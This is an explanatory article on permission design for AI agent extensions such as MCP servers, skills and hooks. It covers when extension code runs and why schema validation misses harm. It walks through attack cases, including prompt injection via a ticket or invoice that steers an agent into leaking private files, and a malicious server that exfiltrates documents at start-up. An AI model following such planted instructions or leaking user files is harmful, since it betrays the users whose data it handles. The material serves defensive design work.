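# Permissions for AI agent extensions: installing, enabling, network access and tool calls

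## Agent extensions and the moments at which their code runs

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it act, for example by reading and editing files, running commands, querying a database or sending a message. The model only produces text. When that text includes a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request and returns the result to the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such programs, calls this program the harness and defines it as everything in the agent except the model. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, it is called the host. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are hosts.

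Hosts come with some tools of their own, and much of the rest comes from extensions, which are third-party packages that a user or company adds to the host. Adding an extension raises several questions that a user often answers with a single click: whether the host may store the package, whether it may start the programs inside, whether those programs may use the network, and whether the model may call the tools they offer. A user could reasonably let the host store the package but deny its programs network access. Whether the host can enforce such a choice depends on when the package's code runs, and much of it can run before the model calls any tool.

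### The forms an extension takes

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the protocol. For each tool, it supplies a name, a description written for the model, and a schema listing the arguments the tool accepts and their types. Despite the name, many MCP servers run on the user's own laptop. The host launches a local server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. A remote server runs on somebody else's machine, and the host sends it HTTP requests. Users can usually tell which kind a server is from its setup instructions. According to Anthropic's MCP guide for Claude Code, a web address means the server is remote and a launch command means it will run locally.

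A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent reads when a task calls for it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a skill loads in three steps. At start-up, the host gives the model only the skill's name and one-line description. If the model judges the skill relevant to a request, it reads the main file, SKILL.md. That file may point to further documents, which the model opens as needed, or to scripts, which it runs through the host's command shell. When a script runs this way, the model receives only its output, not its source code.

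A hook is a command the host runs automatically when a certain event occurs, such as a session beginning, the user submitting a prompt, or a tool call finishing. Anthropic lists thirty such events in its plugin reference for Claude Code. The model has no part in deciding whether a hook runs, so hooks are useful as safeguards. For example, a company can write one that blocks destructive shell commands. But a hook in someone else's package also runs automatically, and its command may have been written by a stranger.

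A Claude Code plugin can bundle skills, hooks, MCP servers and background monitors, so one installation may add all four. The meaning of "plugin" varies among other agents. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *@Skills* that a plugin contains skills in one agent and is a separate category alongside them in another. Even so, plugin formats are converging. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex and OpenHands, an open-source host, both accept Claude Code's plugin format.

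Of the eleven hosts that Barbaste and colleagues examined in July 2026, eight supported both main forms of extension, MCP and skills. Pi supported skills but rejects MCP on principle, recommending command-line tools with written instructions instead. Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent supported neither form. A crawl by Yin and colleagues in the same month found 56,804 published skills in 1,133 GitHub repositories.

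### From download to first tool call

Third-party code can run at seven moments in an extension's life. Their order varies somewhat between hosts, and a package may skip some of them.

| Moment | What sets it off | Third-party code that can run |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching | The user or the host requests the package | Usually none |
| Install scripts and native builds | A package manager installs the package or its dependencies | Commands from the package and from every library it depends on |
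| Process start | The host launches a local server | The whole program, from its first line |
| Session hooks | A session begins or resumes | The hook's command |
| Listing of tools | The host asks a server what it offers | The server's code for composing the answer |
| Tool call | The model requests a tool | The code behind that tool, and any hooks tied to tool calls |
| Between calls | Nothing the user or the model does | Running servers, monitors, unfinished remote jobs |

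A hypothetical plugin connects Claude Code to a company's issue tracker. It contains a skill on writing good tickets, a local MCP server with tools for reading and changing them, and a session-start hook. Claude Code first copies the plugin from a marketplace into a cache folder. Copying files does not execute them, so this step alone exposes the user to very little. Fetching can sometimes run code, however. In its hooks reference, Anthropic mentions helper commands attached to marketplaces, which an administrator can block.

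The plugin's server relies on other people's libraries, which a package manager has to fetch. Package managers such as npm, the usual one for JavaScript, can run commands supplied by each library while installing it, and some libraries compile native code during installation. This can happen well after the user clicks "install". Anthropic's plugin reference recommends a session-start hook that runs npm's install command on first use, and again whenever an update changes the plugin's list of dependencies. A user may therefore approve a plugin on Monday and, after an update, run a newly added library's install scripts on Thursday. Skills can also trigger installations. Barbaste and colleagues note that Codex automatically installs the MCP servers and other dependencies that a skill declares.

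The server starts next. Claude Code enables a plugin on installation unless the publisher or the marketplace has marked it to arrive disabled, and enabling a plugin starts its MCP servers automatically. The host starts each server with an ordinary command line, and the program can then run any of its code without waiting for a message. The Model Context Protocol project removed the opening handshake from the current version of the standard in July 2026, but the handshake had never limited what a server could do before replying.

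Some start commands also download and install the code they run. A common one is npx, which downloads an npm package if the machine lacks it and then runs it. That code was never in the plugin folder, where a careful user might have read it. In a proposal on client security, the Model Context Protocol project observed that hosts offering one-click installation can also run the embedded command without the user ever reviewing it. Start-up code may run more than once in a session, since the Model Context Protocol specification calls for hosts to restart a local server that exits unexpectedly.

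Session hooks fire at about the same time. According to Anthropic, at launch they run before hooks can use the session's MCP servers. The issue-tracker plugin's hook has therefore already run before the model calls any tool.

The host then requests the server's tools. The server's code builds a list of names, descriptions and schemas, and the host passes some or all of it to the model. Those schemas can therefore be checked only after the server's process has been running for a while. The server can also notify the host during a session that its tools have changed, and Claude Code then fetches the new list without reconnecting.

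Most people associate agent permissions with tool calls. The model requests a tool with particular arguments, the host may ask the user for approval, and the server runs the tool. Of the 41 hosts covered in *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), 7 prompt the user before an ordinary MCP call and 32 have no approval step in a default setup. Half of those 32 are development kits rather than finished applications, so a developer building on one could still add a prompt. Plugin code can also run through the agent's own shell. While a plugin is enabled, Claude Code includes its executables in the shell's search path, so the model can start one with a short command.

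Extension code can also run between calls. A local server usually keeps running for the whole session and can read files or open connections when no request is pending. Claude Code plugins can also declare monitors, which are shell commands that run in the background throughout the session and feed their output to the model. Anthropic states that monitors run outside any sandbox, and that disabling a plugin mid-session does not stop monitors that are already running. The second point matters a lot to designers, because a user who has just clicked "disable" will reasonably believe that the plugin's code has stopped.

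### What the code can reach

A local server runs as a process belonging to the user and has the user's permissions by default. It can open any file the user can open, including SSH keys, browser data and the source code of unrelated projects, and it can contact any address the machine can contact. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of file access by local MCP servers, points out that running the server as a separate process does not keep it away from the user's files unless somebody also applies a sandbox policy. It also points out that the prompt asking a user to approve a tool call does not limit which paths the server process can read. The prompt controls only whether the host sends the server a message.

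Hooks are in the same position. In Claude Code, their commands inherit the host's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. Some plugins register functions that Claude Code calls inside its own process, so there is no separate process to restrict.

A skill's privileges depend on where it runs. Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md executes inside a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service and with full local privileges under Claude Code, though Claude Code now offers optional isolation modes. They also describe how a skill can affect later sessions in which nobody invokes it. Many hosts read standing instructions from files such as AGENTS.md at the start of each session, so a script that can write to the project folder can change the agent's behavior by editing those files.

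Some mechanisms look like limits but are not enforced. Claude Code will tell a server, on request, which directories the user is working in so that the server can stay within them, but the server is not required to do so. Changing the default requires confinement, meaning limits that the operating system or runtime imposes on a process from outside. Confinement belongs to the step of enabling an extension.

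A remote server cannot open the user's files. The host sends it the arguments of each call and any access token the user has granted, and it returns text. This exposes the user much less, but the user also cannot see the program. The operator can replace it without anything new arriving on the user's machine, and a long job can continue after the user has closed the host. The returned text also matters, because it goes to a model that may have powerful local tools.

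People may expect a package's description to show what it can do because of an older mechanism, ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024. The model could request only the operations in a plugin's typed, reviewed manifest. Plugin code ran entirely on the provider's servers, so the manifest left out little that could affect the user's computer. A local MCP server also has a typed list of tools, but the list covers only what the model may request from the server process, which can also do a great deal that nobody requested.

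### Three sources of harm

The simplest case is a malicious publisher, who writes a package to steal or destroy something. Publishing is easy because, according to Li and colleagues, the major skill marketplaces require no security review and do not tie publication to a verified identity. In December 2025, security researchers demonstrated working ransomware delivered through a skill. The user had approved the skill once, and that approval silently covered reading and writing files, downloading code and opening network connections from then on. Neither network access nor changes to files required a separate permission.

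An honest publisher can also lose control of an account or a repository. The attacker then inherits every existing installation, along with users' trust in the original author. Approvals for skills usually apply to the skill's name rather than to a specific version of its contents, so altered code runs under the old consent. This case is harder on users than the first because their judgement at installation was correct, and reading reviews or checking the author's reputation would only have confirmed it.

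The third source is prompt injection, which can happen even when the publisher is honest. Language models read instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a web page or a ticket can steer them. Suppose a stranger files a ticket in the issue tracker asking for a private file to be attached. The model reads the ticket and passes the file's path to a tool meant for screenshots. The server, which runs with the user's permissions, opens the file and returns its contents. *My Credentials, Please* studies this pattern, in which an argument chosen by an outsider causes a harmless-looking tool to disclose a file outside its proper scope.

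These sources of harm call for different permissions. Hostile code, whether its publisher wrote it or an intruder added it, can act at any of the seven moments without the model, so a system that prompts the user before each tool call may never show a prompt. A misled model does damage through tool calls, using software that would have passed any inspection at installation. A skill can combine the two, since its publisher supplies both the scripts that run and the instructions that the model follows.

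## Four separate permissions and how they fit together

Separate permissions let a user accept one of these risks without accepting the others. A workable model has four permissions, none of which implies another: installing an extension, enabling it, letting it use the network, and letting the model call its tools.

The clearest statement of this model is clause A7 of *Execution authority*, a design document for the agent in Grida's graphics software. Under A7, installing an extension means acquiring "inert code or metadata". Enabling it starts or registers it, a network permission lets that extension alone reach particular destinations, and a call permission covers a published tool and its arguments. Scripts that run during installation need a separate, fifth permission, with its own confinement, before they run.

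A7 is Grida's design rule, not an industry standard. Grida has probably had little chance to test it on third-party packages, since Grida's *Architecture* rules out a plugin or extension registry in its own implementation. The reasoning still applies to other hosts because it depends on when an extension's code runs and what that code can reach.

### The invoice-reader example

Suppose a clerk wants an agent to enter supplier invoices into the company's accounts, and finds a fictional extension called invoice-reader. It is a local MCP server with two tools: `read_invoice(path)` extracts the details from a PDF file, and `post_entry(account, amount)` records an entry in the company's online ledger. The server has one legitimate network destination, `https://ledger.example.com:443`. It depends on a native PDF library, which the clerk's machine has to compile before the server will work.

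| Permission | Who grants it | What it covers | What it leaves out | How long it lasts | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install | The user or an administrator | Fetching and storing one version of the package | Running any of its code | Until someone removes or replaces that version | An installer that runs no package scripts |
| Build | The user, or an administrator's policy | Running install-time code, here to compile the PDF library | Starting the server | One build | A sandbox around the build |
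| Enable | The user or an administrator | Starting or registering one extension, with stated access to files and processes | Network access and tool calls | Until someone disables the extension | The host's launcher, and confinement of the process |
| Network | The user or an administrator | Connections from that extension to named destinations | What the extension sends there, and every other extension's connections | Until someone withdraws it | Network limits on the process, often with a proxy |
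| Call | The user, or a standing rule the user has set | One tool with particular arguments | Anything the process does on its own | One call, or as long as the rule stands | The host, before it passes on the call |

Clause A7 sets no durations, so each host has to choose its own. The durations in the table are based on the purpose of each permission. For example, a build permission isn't needed after the build ends.

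In Grida's *MCP and Connectors*, which applies A7 to MCP servers, the permission to build is separate from the permission to install, and it covers package resolvers, lifecycle scripts, programs that verify the package, and even the first launch. An installer that briefly starts a server to check that it works therefore exceeds the install permission.

Enabling an extension also sets which files it can read. The invoice-reader server needs only the invoice folder, so the clerk should not enable it with access to the whole home directory.

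The permissions apply a little differently to other kinds of extension. The user doesn't install or build a remote server, and enables it by registering its address and credentials. The host can control only its own connection to that address. Enabling a skill makes its description available to the model. Any scripts in the skill run in the host's shell, so the restrictions on that shell have to limit what they can do.

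### Whose permission it is

A host has to record permissions for each principal, a party whose permissions it tracks and enforces separately. Definitions vary in breadth. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts five layers of principals, from the human user down to the service that carries out a request. Grida treats each running extension as a separate principal from the host, the agent's shell commands and every other extension.

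The clerk might also use an extension that publishes reports to a file-sharing site. If the host keeps one list of allowed destinations for everything, the list must include both the site and the ledger. The invoice-reader server can then send invoices to the file-sharing site, although nobody approved this. Removing the site from the list would prevent that but break the publishing extension. Grida rejects the shared list for this kind of reason, and requires that withdrawing one extension's network access leave other principals unaffected.

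Separate records are not enough if the extensions share a process, because code in the same process shares memory, credentials and open files, however the host labels it. Grida therefore requires separate compartments for principals that do not trust one another.

The model can request to use a permission but must not be able to create or widen one. Otherwise, a prompt injection hidden in an invoice could grant permissions as well as request them. In Grida's design, a trusted part of the host shows the user the exact destination and records the user's answer. Components that untrusted content can influence may submit a request, but they cannot record that the user agreed.

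Designers can easily make the mistake of treating a setting in a configuration file as permission. Grida's configuration for an MCP server includes an `enabled` field, and many agents can edit files. If the host treated `enabled: true` as permission, an agent misled by a malicious invoice could start a new server by changing one word. Grida avoids this by treating the stored entry only as a setting and requiring the user to grant permission through the user's own controls.

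The same rule limits delegation. When an agent creates a subagent to do part of a task, the subagent receives only the permissions that it has declared a need for and that its parent may pass on. By default, the subagent does not inherit its parent's network destinations or credentials.

### Sixteen settings, six states

Four yes/no permissions have sixteen possible combinations, but many of them have the same effect. If the extension is not installed, the other three permissions make no difference, so eight combinations amount to one state. If it is installed but not enabled, the network and tool call permissions have no effect, so another four combinations amount to a second state. The four combinations with the extension installed and enabled all behave differently.

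| State | Settings it covers | What invoice-reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Not installed | 8 | Nothing |
| Installed, not enabled | 4 | Nothing; its files sit on the disk |
| Enabled, no network, no calls | 1 | Run, and read the files its confinement allows |
| Enabled, network allowed, no calls | 1 | Run, read those files and send data out |
| Enabled, no network, calls allowed | 1 | Read invoices for the model, but not post entries |
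| Enabled, network allowed, calls allowed | 1 | Everything the clerk wanted, and anything else its limits permit |

The table simplifies in one respect. A host can allow `read_invoice` and refuse `post_entry`, so real systems have more settings than these.

The "installed, not enabled" state is harmless only if installation ran no code. If a package manager ran the PDF library's install script with the clerk's full permissions, the script could have copied files or left a program behind. This is why the build permission has to be separate. It is not in the table because it ends before the server starts.

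Permissions that have no effect can still cause trouble later. Suppose the clerk uninstalls invoice-reader but the host keeps its network permission on record. A different package with the same name could then inherit that permission and gain access to the ledger. A host can prevent this by deleting an extension's other permissions when the user uninstalls it.

Enabling a server without allowing network access or tool calls is useful for inspecting it. A local server can list its tools without a network connection, so the clerk can read the list before allowing anything more. But the server may already have read files and kept copies, which it could send out if it later gets network access.

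**Enabled, network allowed, no tool approved.** The extension's server is running, so it can read the invoices folder and send the files over the network, even if the clerk has clicked "deny" on every prompt. The extension looks idle to the clerk because no tool calls appear in the conversation. Rules about tool calls cannot stop the server from sending the files, because it does so without a tool call.

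This state is also common. On a host that asks only about tool calls and does not confine servers, every local server is in this state from launch until the user approves a call. If the user refuses every call, the server stays in it for the whole session. Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How to Ask For Permission*, warn that people may think an application cannot use a permission granted at installation until they confirm it again at run time. A prompt before each tool call could easily lead users to think that a server cannot use the network until they approve a call.

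The possible damage depends on the other limits. With unrestricted network access, a thief can send the data anywhere. If the server can contact only `ledger.example.com`, the thief has to get the data out through the ledger service, which is much harder. This state also has honest uses, such as downloading a list of account names at start-up so that the server's tools respond faster. A host that monitors only tool calls cannot distinguish that download from theft.

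With the network off and calls allowed, the clerk can use the extension to read invoices but must post entries by hand. The server cannot send anything out, but a network permission limits only one extension. The server's results go to the model, which may have another tool that can send them out.

### Consent at installation

The main alternative is to ask the user once, at installation, for permission to install the extension, start it, connect it and use its tools. Desktop software has traditionally worked much like this, with each application inheriting all the privileges of the person who runs it.

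There is a reasonable case for this blanket consent. The clerk installs invoice-reader to use it, so asking separately whether to start it may seem pointless. A dishonest publisher can also do harm with only the permissions the job requires, for example by posting false entries. The clerk might consider a single question carefully but pay very little attention to four. And if a host cannot confine processes, separate switches would lead the clerk to expect protection that the host cannot provide.

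The point about confinement is correct. Grida addresses it by withholding an extension when the host cannot enforce its limits, but does not fully meet its own standard. According to Grida's *Desktop agent authority*, the Windows desktop application withholds the command shell but still offers file tools without the containment the standard requires.

The rest of the case for blanket consent assumes that users know what they are agreeing to. They cannot fully know this with an MCP server, because the host learns which tools the server offers only after starting it. Blanket consent also prevents partial use. A clerk who wants help reading invoices but prefers to post ledger entries personally must accept both or neither. A dishonest extension can still abuse the permissions it needs, for example by posting false ledger entries, but separate permissions can keep it from also stealing SSH keys.

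A more careful version shows users a list of permissions before installation. In early Android, developers declared the permissions their apps needed, and users saw them on the final installation page, where they could only accept them all or cancel. Chrome extensions work similarly. Developers declare permissions in a manifest, and users see warnings at installation.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether people noticed and understood Android's permission lists. They surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed 25 others, watching them install a coupon app on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% reported looking at permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory, 4 of 24 participants looked, and 10 did not know the list existed. The laboratory sample was small, but its result was close to the survey's. *Bayesian Evaluation of User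 App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (2020) cites a study from four years after Felt's in which 13% of participants clicked to view the permissions.

Fewer people understood permissions than paid attention to them. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents (3%) answered all three of their permission questions correctly. Of the 109 people asked about the permission labelled "Full Internet access", 11% identified exactly what it allowed. The scoring was strict, since a respondent had to choose every correct option and no wrong ones. But only about 41% of that group recognised that an app could use the permission to send information to its own server, which is the use that matters most for data theft, and a third said they did not know what the permission did.

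Install-time lists may still be useful despite these results. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation, and Felt and colleagues concluded that the system was "neither a total success nor a complete failure". They suggested that the attentive minority could warn others through reviews, which 71% of survey respondents had consulted. Android also enforced permissions whether or not anyone read them, so an app without permission to send text messages could not send any.

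The study is therefore stronger evidence against one long list than against dividing permissions. Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions, but a user installing an app could only accept or reject the whole set it requested. People who configure coding agents may also read more carefully than phone users did in 2011, though designing a host on that assumption would be unwise.

### Consent at first use

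Another approach is to ask the user for a permission only when an application needs it. Android adopted this for its more dangerous permissions in version 6.0, according to CommonsWare's *Requesting Permissions*. The user can see why the permission is needed, and can refuse one request without giving up the application. Android still grants low-risk permissions automatically at installation, according to Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*.

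Prompts at the moment of use interrupt people who are trying to do something else. In slides for *How to Ask For Permission*, Felt and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which 95% of participants consented to fake versions of the Windows prompt for administrator access.

An extension such as an MCP server may first use the network while it starts, before the clerk has asked the agent for anything. The host can prompt about that connection only if something outside the process intercepts it. Grida does this for some shell commands by sending their traffic through a proxy, which queries the host about each new destination. First-use prompts can therefore be one way to grant network permission, but the process must still be confined.

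Android is a poor precedent for network access because it treats internet access as a low-risk permission, which users can refuse only by uninstalling the app. CommonsWare calls this the biggest exception to the rule that such permissions have limited impact, and says the exception exists because so many apps use the internet. A separate switch for network access is possible. GrapheneOS, a variant of Android, lets users deny an app both direct and indirect network access, according to project text quoted in *Google Apps Private with Network Disabled?*, a thread on its forum.

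### Other layered designs

Two companies that sell infrastructure for agents have proposed layered designs. NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* describes three independent layers, all of which must permit an action before an agent can take it. The network must allow the destination, the service's credentials must be valid and suitably limited, and policy must allow that class of action. In the invoice example, the network would allow connections to the ledger service, a separate proxy would hold the ledger password, and policy could let the agent draft an entry but require a person to review it before it is posted.

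NVIDIA's model keeps the raw password out of the agent's process, which is a useful addition. Clause A7 does not cover this, though Grida has a separate clause on credentials. But NVIDIA's layers govern what an agent does in its workspace and do not include permission to install or enable an individual extension. The model restricts package downloads to approved sources but does not specify what a package may do when it starts.

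*The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock, August 2026) sets out Cloudflare's proposal to tie an agent's permissions to a task. When a task begins, the system uses an approved template and the authority of whoever started the task to work out the most the agent may do. The agent can ask for less than this but never for more, and its permissions expire when the task ends. The host checks tool calls and the network checks connections, so a fault in one check does not automatically defeat the other.

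Permissions can also shrink during a task. Silverlock describes an agent that compares a payment report with two company ledgers every night. At the start, the agent is allowed to contact the payment processor and open support cases. When it requests the protected report, the system closes both routes before releasing the data to the model. Later, the agent reads a ledger entry containing planted instructions to attach the full account history to a support case. The host blocks the call, and the network would block a direct connection to the same destination.

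The four-permission model has no equivalent to this. Its network permission stays the same whether invoice-reader has opened one harmless test file or every invoice in the folder. Silverlock's model does not separate installation from enabling, and it controls local programs only where their traffic and tool calls pass through its checks. The two models work well together, with the extension's permissions as an outer limit and the task's permissions as a narrower limit inside it.

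Surapani and colleagues review 89 sources on agent authorization, taking the tool call as their basic unit. That unit suits their main question, whether an agent is acting within the authority a person gave it, but it suits an extension's start-up code less well.

### Fewer prompts than permissions

A host can keep the four permissions separate in its records without asking users about each one separately. A separate dialog for each permission would probably justify the most practical objection to the four-permission model, which is that it requires more decisions from users who already ignore one question.

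*How to Ask For Permission*, by Felt and colleagues, recommends choosing how to grant each permission according to its risk and use. A platform can grant a permission automatically if the effect is minor or easy to undo. It can build others into the user's task, so that picking a photo in the system's file chooser gives an app access to that photo. It should interrupt with a dialog only when neither method works, and keep installation warnings as a last resort.

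They applied the method to 83 smartphone permissions. They assigned 55% to automatic approval and 23% to controls within the task, leaving 16% for dialogs and 6% for installation warnings. They also checked twenty popular iPhone apps and found that, under this scheme, users would have seen an average of 0.25 dialogs per app.

For invoice-reader, the clerk's click on "add" can serve as the install permission. The host can approve the build by policy, provided the compiler runs in a sandbox with no access to the network or the clerk's files. One set-up screen can then have two switches, one to start the server with access to the invoices folder and one to let it contact `ledger.example.com`. The clerk can authorise `read_invoice` for a particular invoice by picking that file in the host's file chooser. Only `post_entry` needs a dialog each time, showing the account and amount. An administrator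 could make most of these decisions in advance for a whole company.

The clerk sees one screen at set-up and a question before each posting, which is not much more than blanket consent would involve. But the host now stores the clerk's five answers separately, so if the clerk later decides to post entries by hand, they can switch off the network permission and keep using the extension to read invoices.

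The smartphone figures may be too optimistic for agents. Felt and colleagues described their evaluation as preliminary, and controls built into a task work best when the user starts the action, whereas the model starts most of an agent's actions. If the clerk says "process this month's invoices" and goes to lunch, nobody is there to pick each file, so the host needs a standing rule that limits `read_invoice` to the right folder.

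## What schema validation checks and what it cannot see

Before a host asks the clerk for any of these permissions, it usually checks that the extension's files are in the right format, a step called schema validation. A schema is a machine-readable list of the fields a document may contain, the type of each field, and which fields are required. A validator compares a document with the schema and passes or fails it. Hosts need this check, but people easily overestimate it because "valid" sounds like "safe".

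A host can validate three parts of an extension, at different times.

| What the host checks | In invoice-reader | When the host can check it | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package manifest | The name, version, author and licence | After fetching the package, before starting anything | The file is well formed |
| Server configuration | The start command and its arguments | Before starting the server | The host knows what to launch and how |
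| Tool calls | The arguments of `read_invoice` and the details it returns | Only once the server is running | The messages have the right fields and types |

### Agent Plugins 1.0.0

Agent Plugins 1.0.0, published on 24 July 2026, is an open standard for packaging skills and MCP servers so that one plugin works in many hosts. Kirschner (2026), one of the standard's maintainers, writes in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* that Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel developed it together. Its validation rules are strict, so it is a good case for seeing how much such rules can check.

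A plugin is a folder with a manifest, `plugin.json`, at the top. The manifest may contain only ten top-level fields: `$schema`, `name`, `version`, `description`, `author`, `homepage`, `repository`, `license`, `keywords` and `extensions`. Only `name` and `$schema`, which identifies the version of the standard, are required. The host checks the manifest before it looks at the plugin's components. If it finds an unknown field, it must report the field and ignore it. For almost any other error, such as a missing name, it must reject the plugin without running any of its components.

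The checks are shallow. The `homepage` field must contain text, but a host may not reject a plugin just because the text isn't a web address. The same rule applies to version numbers and licences. The host doesn't have to confirm that the named author wrote the package.

The standard specifies where components go, so a reviewer knows where to look. Skills go in a folder called `skills/`, server configuration goes in `mcp.json`, and the manifest cannot change these locations. Parts that only one host supports, such as hooks, go in a separate folder named after that host's web domain, and the standard has no rules for validating its contents. A plugin can therefore pass every check in the standard and still contain a hook that one host ignores and another runs at the start of each session.

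In `mcp.json`, the entry for a local server contains a start command and, optionally, arguments, environment variables and a working directory. The command must be a single program name or path, such as `./bin/server`, and the host passes the arguments separately. The host never has to interpret shell text written by a stranger, so it cannot accidentally run a second command hidden in that text.

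But the single program can be anything, including a downloader such as `npx`, which one of the standard's examples uses. A valid entry with a bare name like `npx` could also start different programs on two hosts, because each host decides whether the plugin's own search-path setting affects the lookup.

Path containment is the rule that looks most like a security boundary. Any file that the host reads or runs from the package must be inside the plugin's folder, even after the host follows symbolic links, so a command such as `../bin/server` fails. This prevents a package from making the host open or launch something elsewhere on the disk. It does not restrict the program once the host has started it. Agent Plugins states that these rules "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess or restrict paths supplied at runtime".

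Some of the server's code may not be in the folder that the host checked. The standard gives each plugin a writable data folder that survives updates, and recommends it for installed dependencies and generated code. Installing those dependencies can also compile native code that isn't mentioned in any of the package's scripts.

### Tool schemas since July 2026

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), every tool must have a schema for its arguments, and may have one for its results.

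The protocol version released on 28 July 2026 loosened the rules for both. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), tool schemas can now use any keyword in the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, the standard language for such schemas, and a structured result can be any JSON value. An argument schema must still describe an object, but it can now include alternatives and conditions. For example, the schema for `post_entry` could require a currency only when the account is foreign.

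Richer schemas also make the validator easier to attack. A schema can refer to another schema by its web address, and a host that fetched it automatically would let the server choose where the host connects. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids automatic fetching. It also recommends limiting schema depth or validation time, because a malicious schema could keep the validator running indefinitely. These rules protect the host's validator but do not limit the server process.

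The protocol also relies heavily on servers to validate their own inputs and outputs. Servers must validate the arguments they receive and return results that match their schemas, while hosts are only advised to validate results. A host that doesn't trust a server should validate both the arguments and the results itself.

In *Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Pelov (2026) argues that a type declaration is not a contract. The party that writes the schema is describing its own behavior, and nobody else confirms that the description is accurate. Pelov also points out that a tool can conform fully even if its input schema accepts any object and it has no schema for its results. The host may therefore learn very little from a successful validation, even about the format of the messages.

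### Two servers that pass the same checks

Suppose two publishers each offer a version of invoice-reader. The manifests, server configurations, tool descriptions and schemas are identical, and both servers return the same details when given the same invoice. The two versions differ only in the program that the start command runs.

The benign server only waits for requests. The malicious server, as soon as it starts, reads other documents in the clerk's home folder and sends them to an address unrelated to the ledger. It then answers the host's first message normally.

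Schema validation cannot tell these servers apart. A validator's result depends only on the manifest, the configuration and the messages, which are the same for both servers, so the result must be the same too. A stricter schema might reject both, but no schema could reject only the dishonest one. To separate them, the host needs information that differs between them, such as their code or a record of the files and connections each process opens. Comparing digital fingerprints of the two packages would show that they differ, but not which one steals documents.

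The theft happens before the host and server exchange any messages. Later, the dishonest server could also open a second file while answering an ordinary `read_invoice` call. Schema validation checks messages and the package's files, and these effects appear in neither.

### Declared permissions and actual behavior

Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, gives a formal version of what a host would need to check. Let P be the set of permissions a plugin declares, and let B be the set of operations it performs when it runs. For each operation o, let π(o) be the permissions that the operation requires. The plugin stays within its declaration if

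π(o) ⊆ P for every operation o in B.

For invoice-reader, P might contain permissions to read the invoices folder and to contact the ledger. Opening an invoice satisfies the condition, but a single operation that P doesn't permit, such as opening an SSH key, violates it.

Ge defines a malicious plugin as one that does its legitimate job but also breaches this condition. That is a little harsh on careless publishers. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes that a server's code and description can stop matching simply because the documentation was neglected. A host should block the undeclared operation whether the cause is malice or neglect.

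Schema validation can check only that a permission declaration is written correctly. The Agent Plugins manifest has no field for permissions, so there is no declaration to check. Other formats have such a field. Ge examined OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose skills declare permissions in their metadata, and found that no runtime sandbox compared those declarations with what the skills did.

Watching a plugin run gives some evidence about B, but only for the period observed. A server that waits a week before reading anything suspicious will pass a one-hour test. Confinement handles this better, because an operating system that blocks every operation outside P does so no matter when the server attempts one.

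Ge also tested whether language models could catch malicious tool calls, using 1,081 samples. Five models caught between 93% and 98.5% of the calls that came from prompt injection or poisoned documents. Calls from malicious plugins were harder to catch. The models that kept a reasonable balance between catches and false alarms caught 75% to 94% of them. All the samples were tool calls, so a model that caught every malicious one would still have missed the dishonest server's theft at start-up.

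*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding standard. It proposes four properties that an agent needs for its actions to reflect what the user intended. One, tool integrity, requires every skill, plugin or script to be "confined to its declared interface and documented behavior". The system must prevent hidden side effects, such as reading unrelated files, contacting unadvertised addresses or running extra commands.

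Tool integrity covers some harms that Ge's condition misses. If invoice-reader secretly posted every entry twice, it would satisfy Ge's condition because it would need only the permissions it declared, but it would violate tool integrity because the second posting is undocumented. However, tool integrity depends heavily on what the documentation says. If a publisher writes that a tool "may collect data to improve the service", a lot of snooping counts as documented. Qu and colleagues also describe hidden side effects mainly in terms of invocations, and a designer should apply the same standard to start-up.

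They concede that current techniques can enforce tool integrity only partly. Analyzing code before installation can miss behavior that is disguised or depends on context, and a sandbox cannot stop a program from misusing the access it legitimately has. Of the eleven defenses they compared, six did not address tool integrity and five provided it in part. A host can realistically aim to enforce Ge's condition through confinement, and use code review and testing to look for abuses that confinement does not prevent.

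### What published plugins declare

Sahu (2026), in *Packaged, But Not Portable*, measured how many real plugins follow the Agent Plugins standard. The dataset, AgentPluginZoo, contains 68,072 plugins from 30,655 public GitHub repositories. Sahu used code searches to find promising repositories, then listed every file in each one and picked out the folders that looked like plugins. Listing every file mattered because a search returns only what matches its query. In an early attempt that searched for one vendor's layout, 89% of the plugins found used that layout.

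Only 6.2% of the plugins had a valid manifest, but most of the failures were trivial. When Sahu gave every manifest a correct `$schema` field and changed nothing else, 96.6% of them would load. That figure doesn't account for file location, and only 19.7% of the plugins have a manifest where the standard requires it, so most developers would also have to move or copy the file.

The fields that hosts must ignore are more relevant to permission design. After the same one-line repair, 40.2% of the plugins (27,291) would load with at least one field discarded. The most common discarded fields were `skills`, `mcpServers`, `commands`, `hooks` and `agents`. Many plugin authors were trying to list what their plugin contains, but the standard has no place for that in the manifest. If an author adds a `hooks` field to disclose that the plugin runs commands automatically, a conforming host reports the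 field as unknown and ignores it.

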